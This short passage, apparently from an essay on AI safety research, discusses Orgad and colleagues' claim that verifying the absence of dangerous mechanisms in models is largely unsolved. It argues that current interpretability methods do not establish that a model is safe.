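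Orgad and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. That may be true, but they also say that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. Their argument supports more research on the problem, but it doesn't justify citing today's methods as proof that a model is safe.
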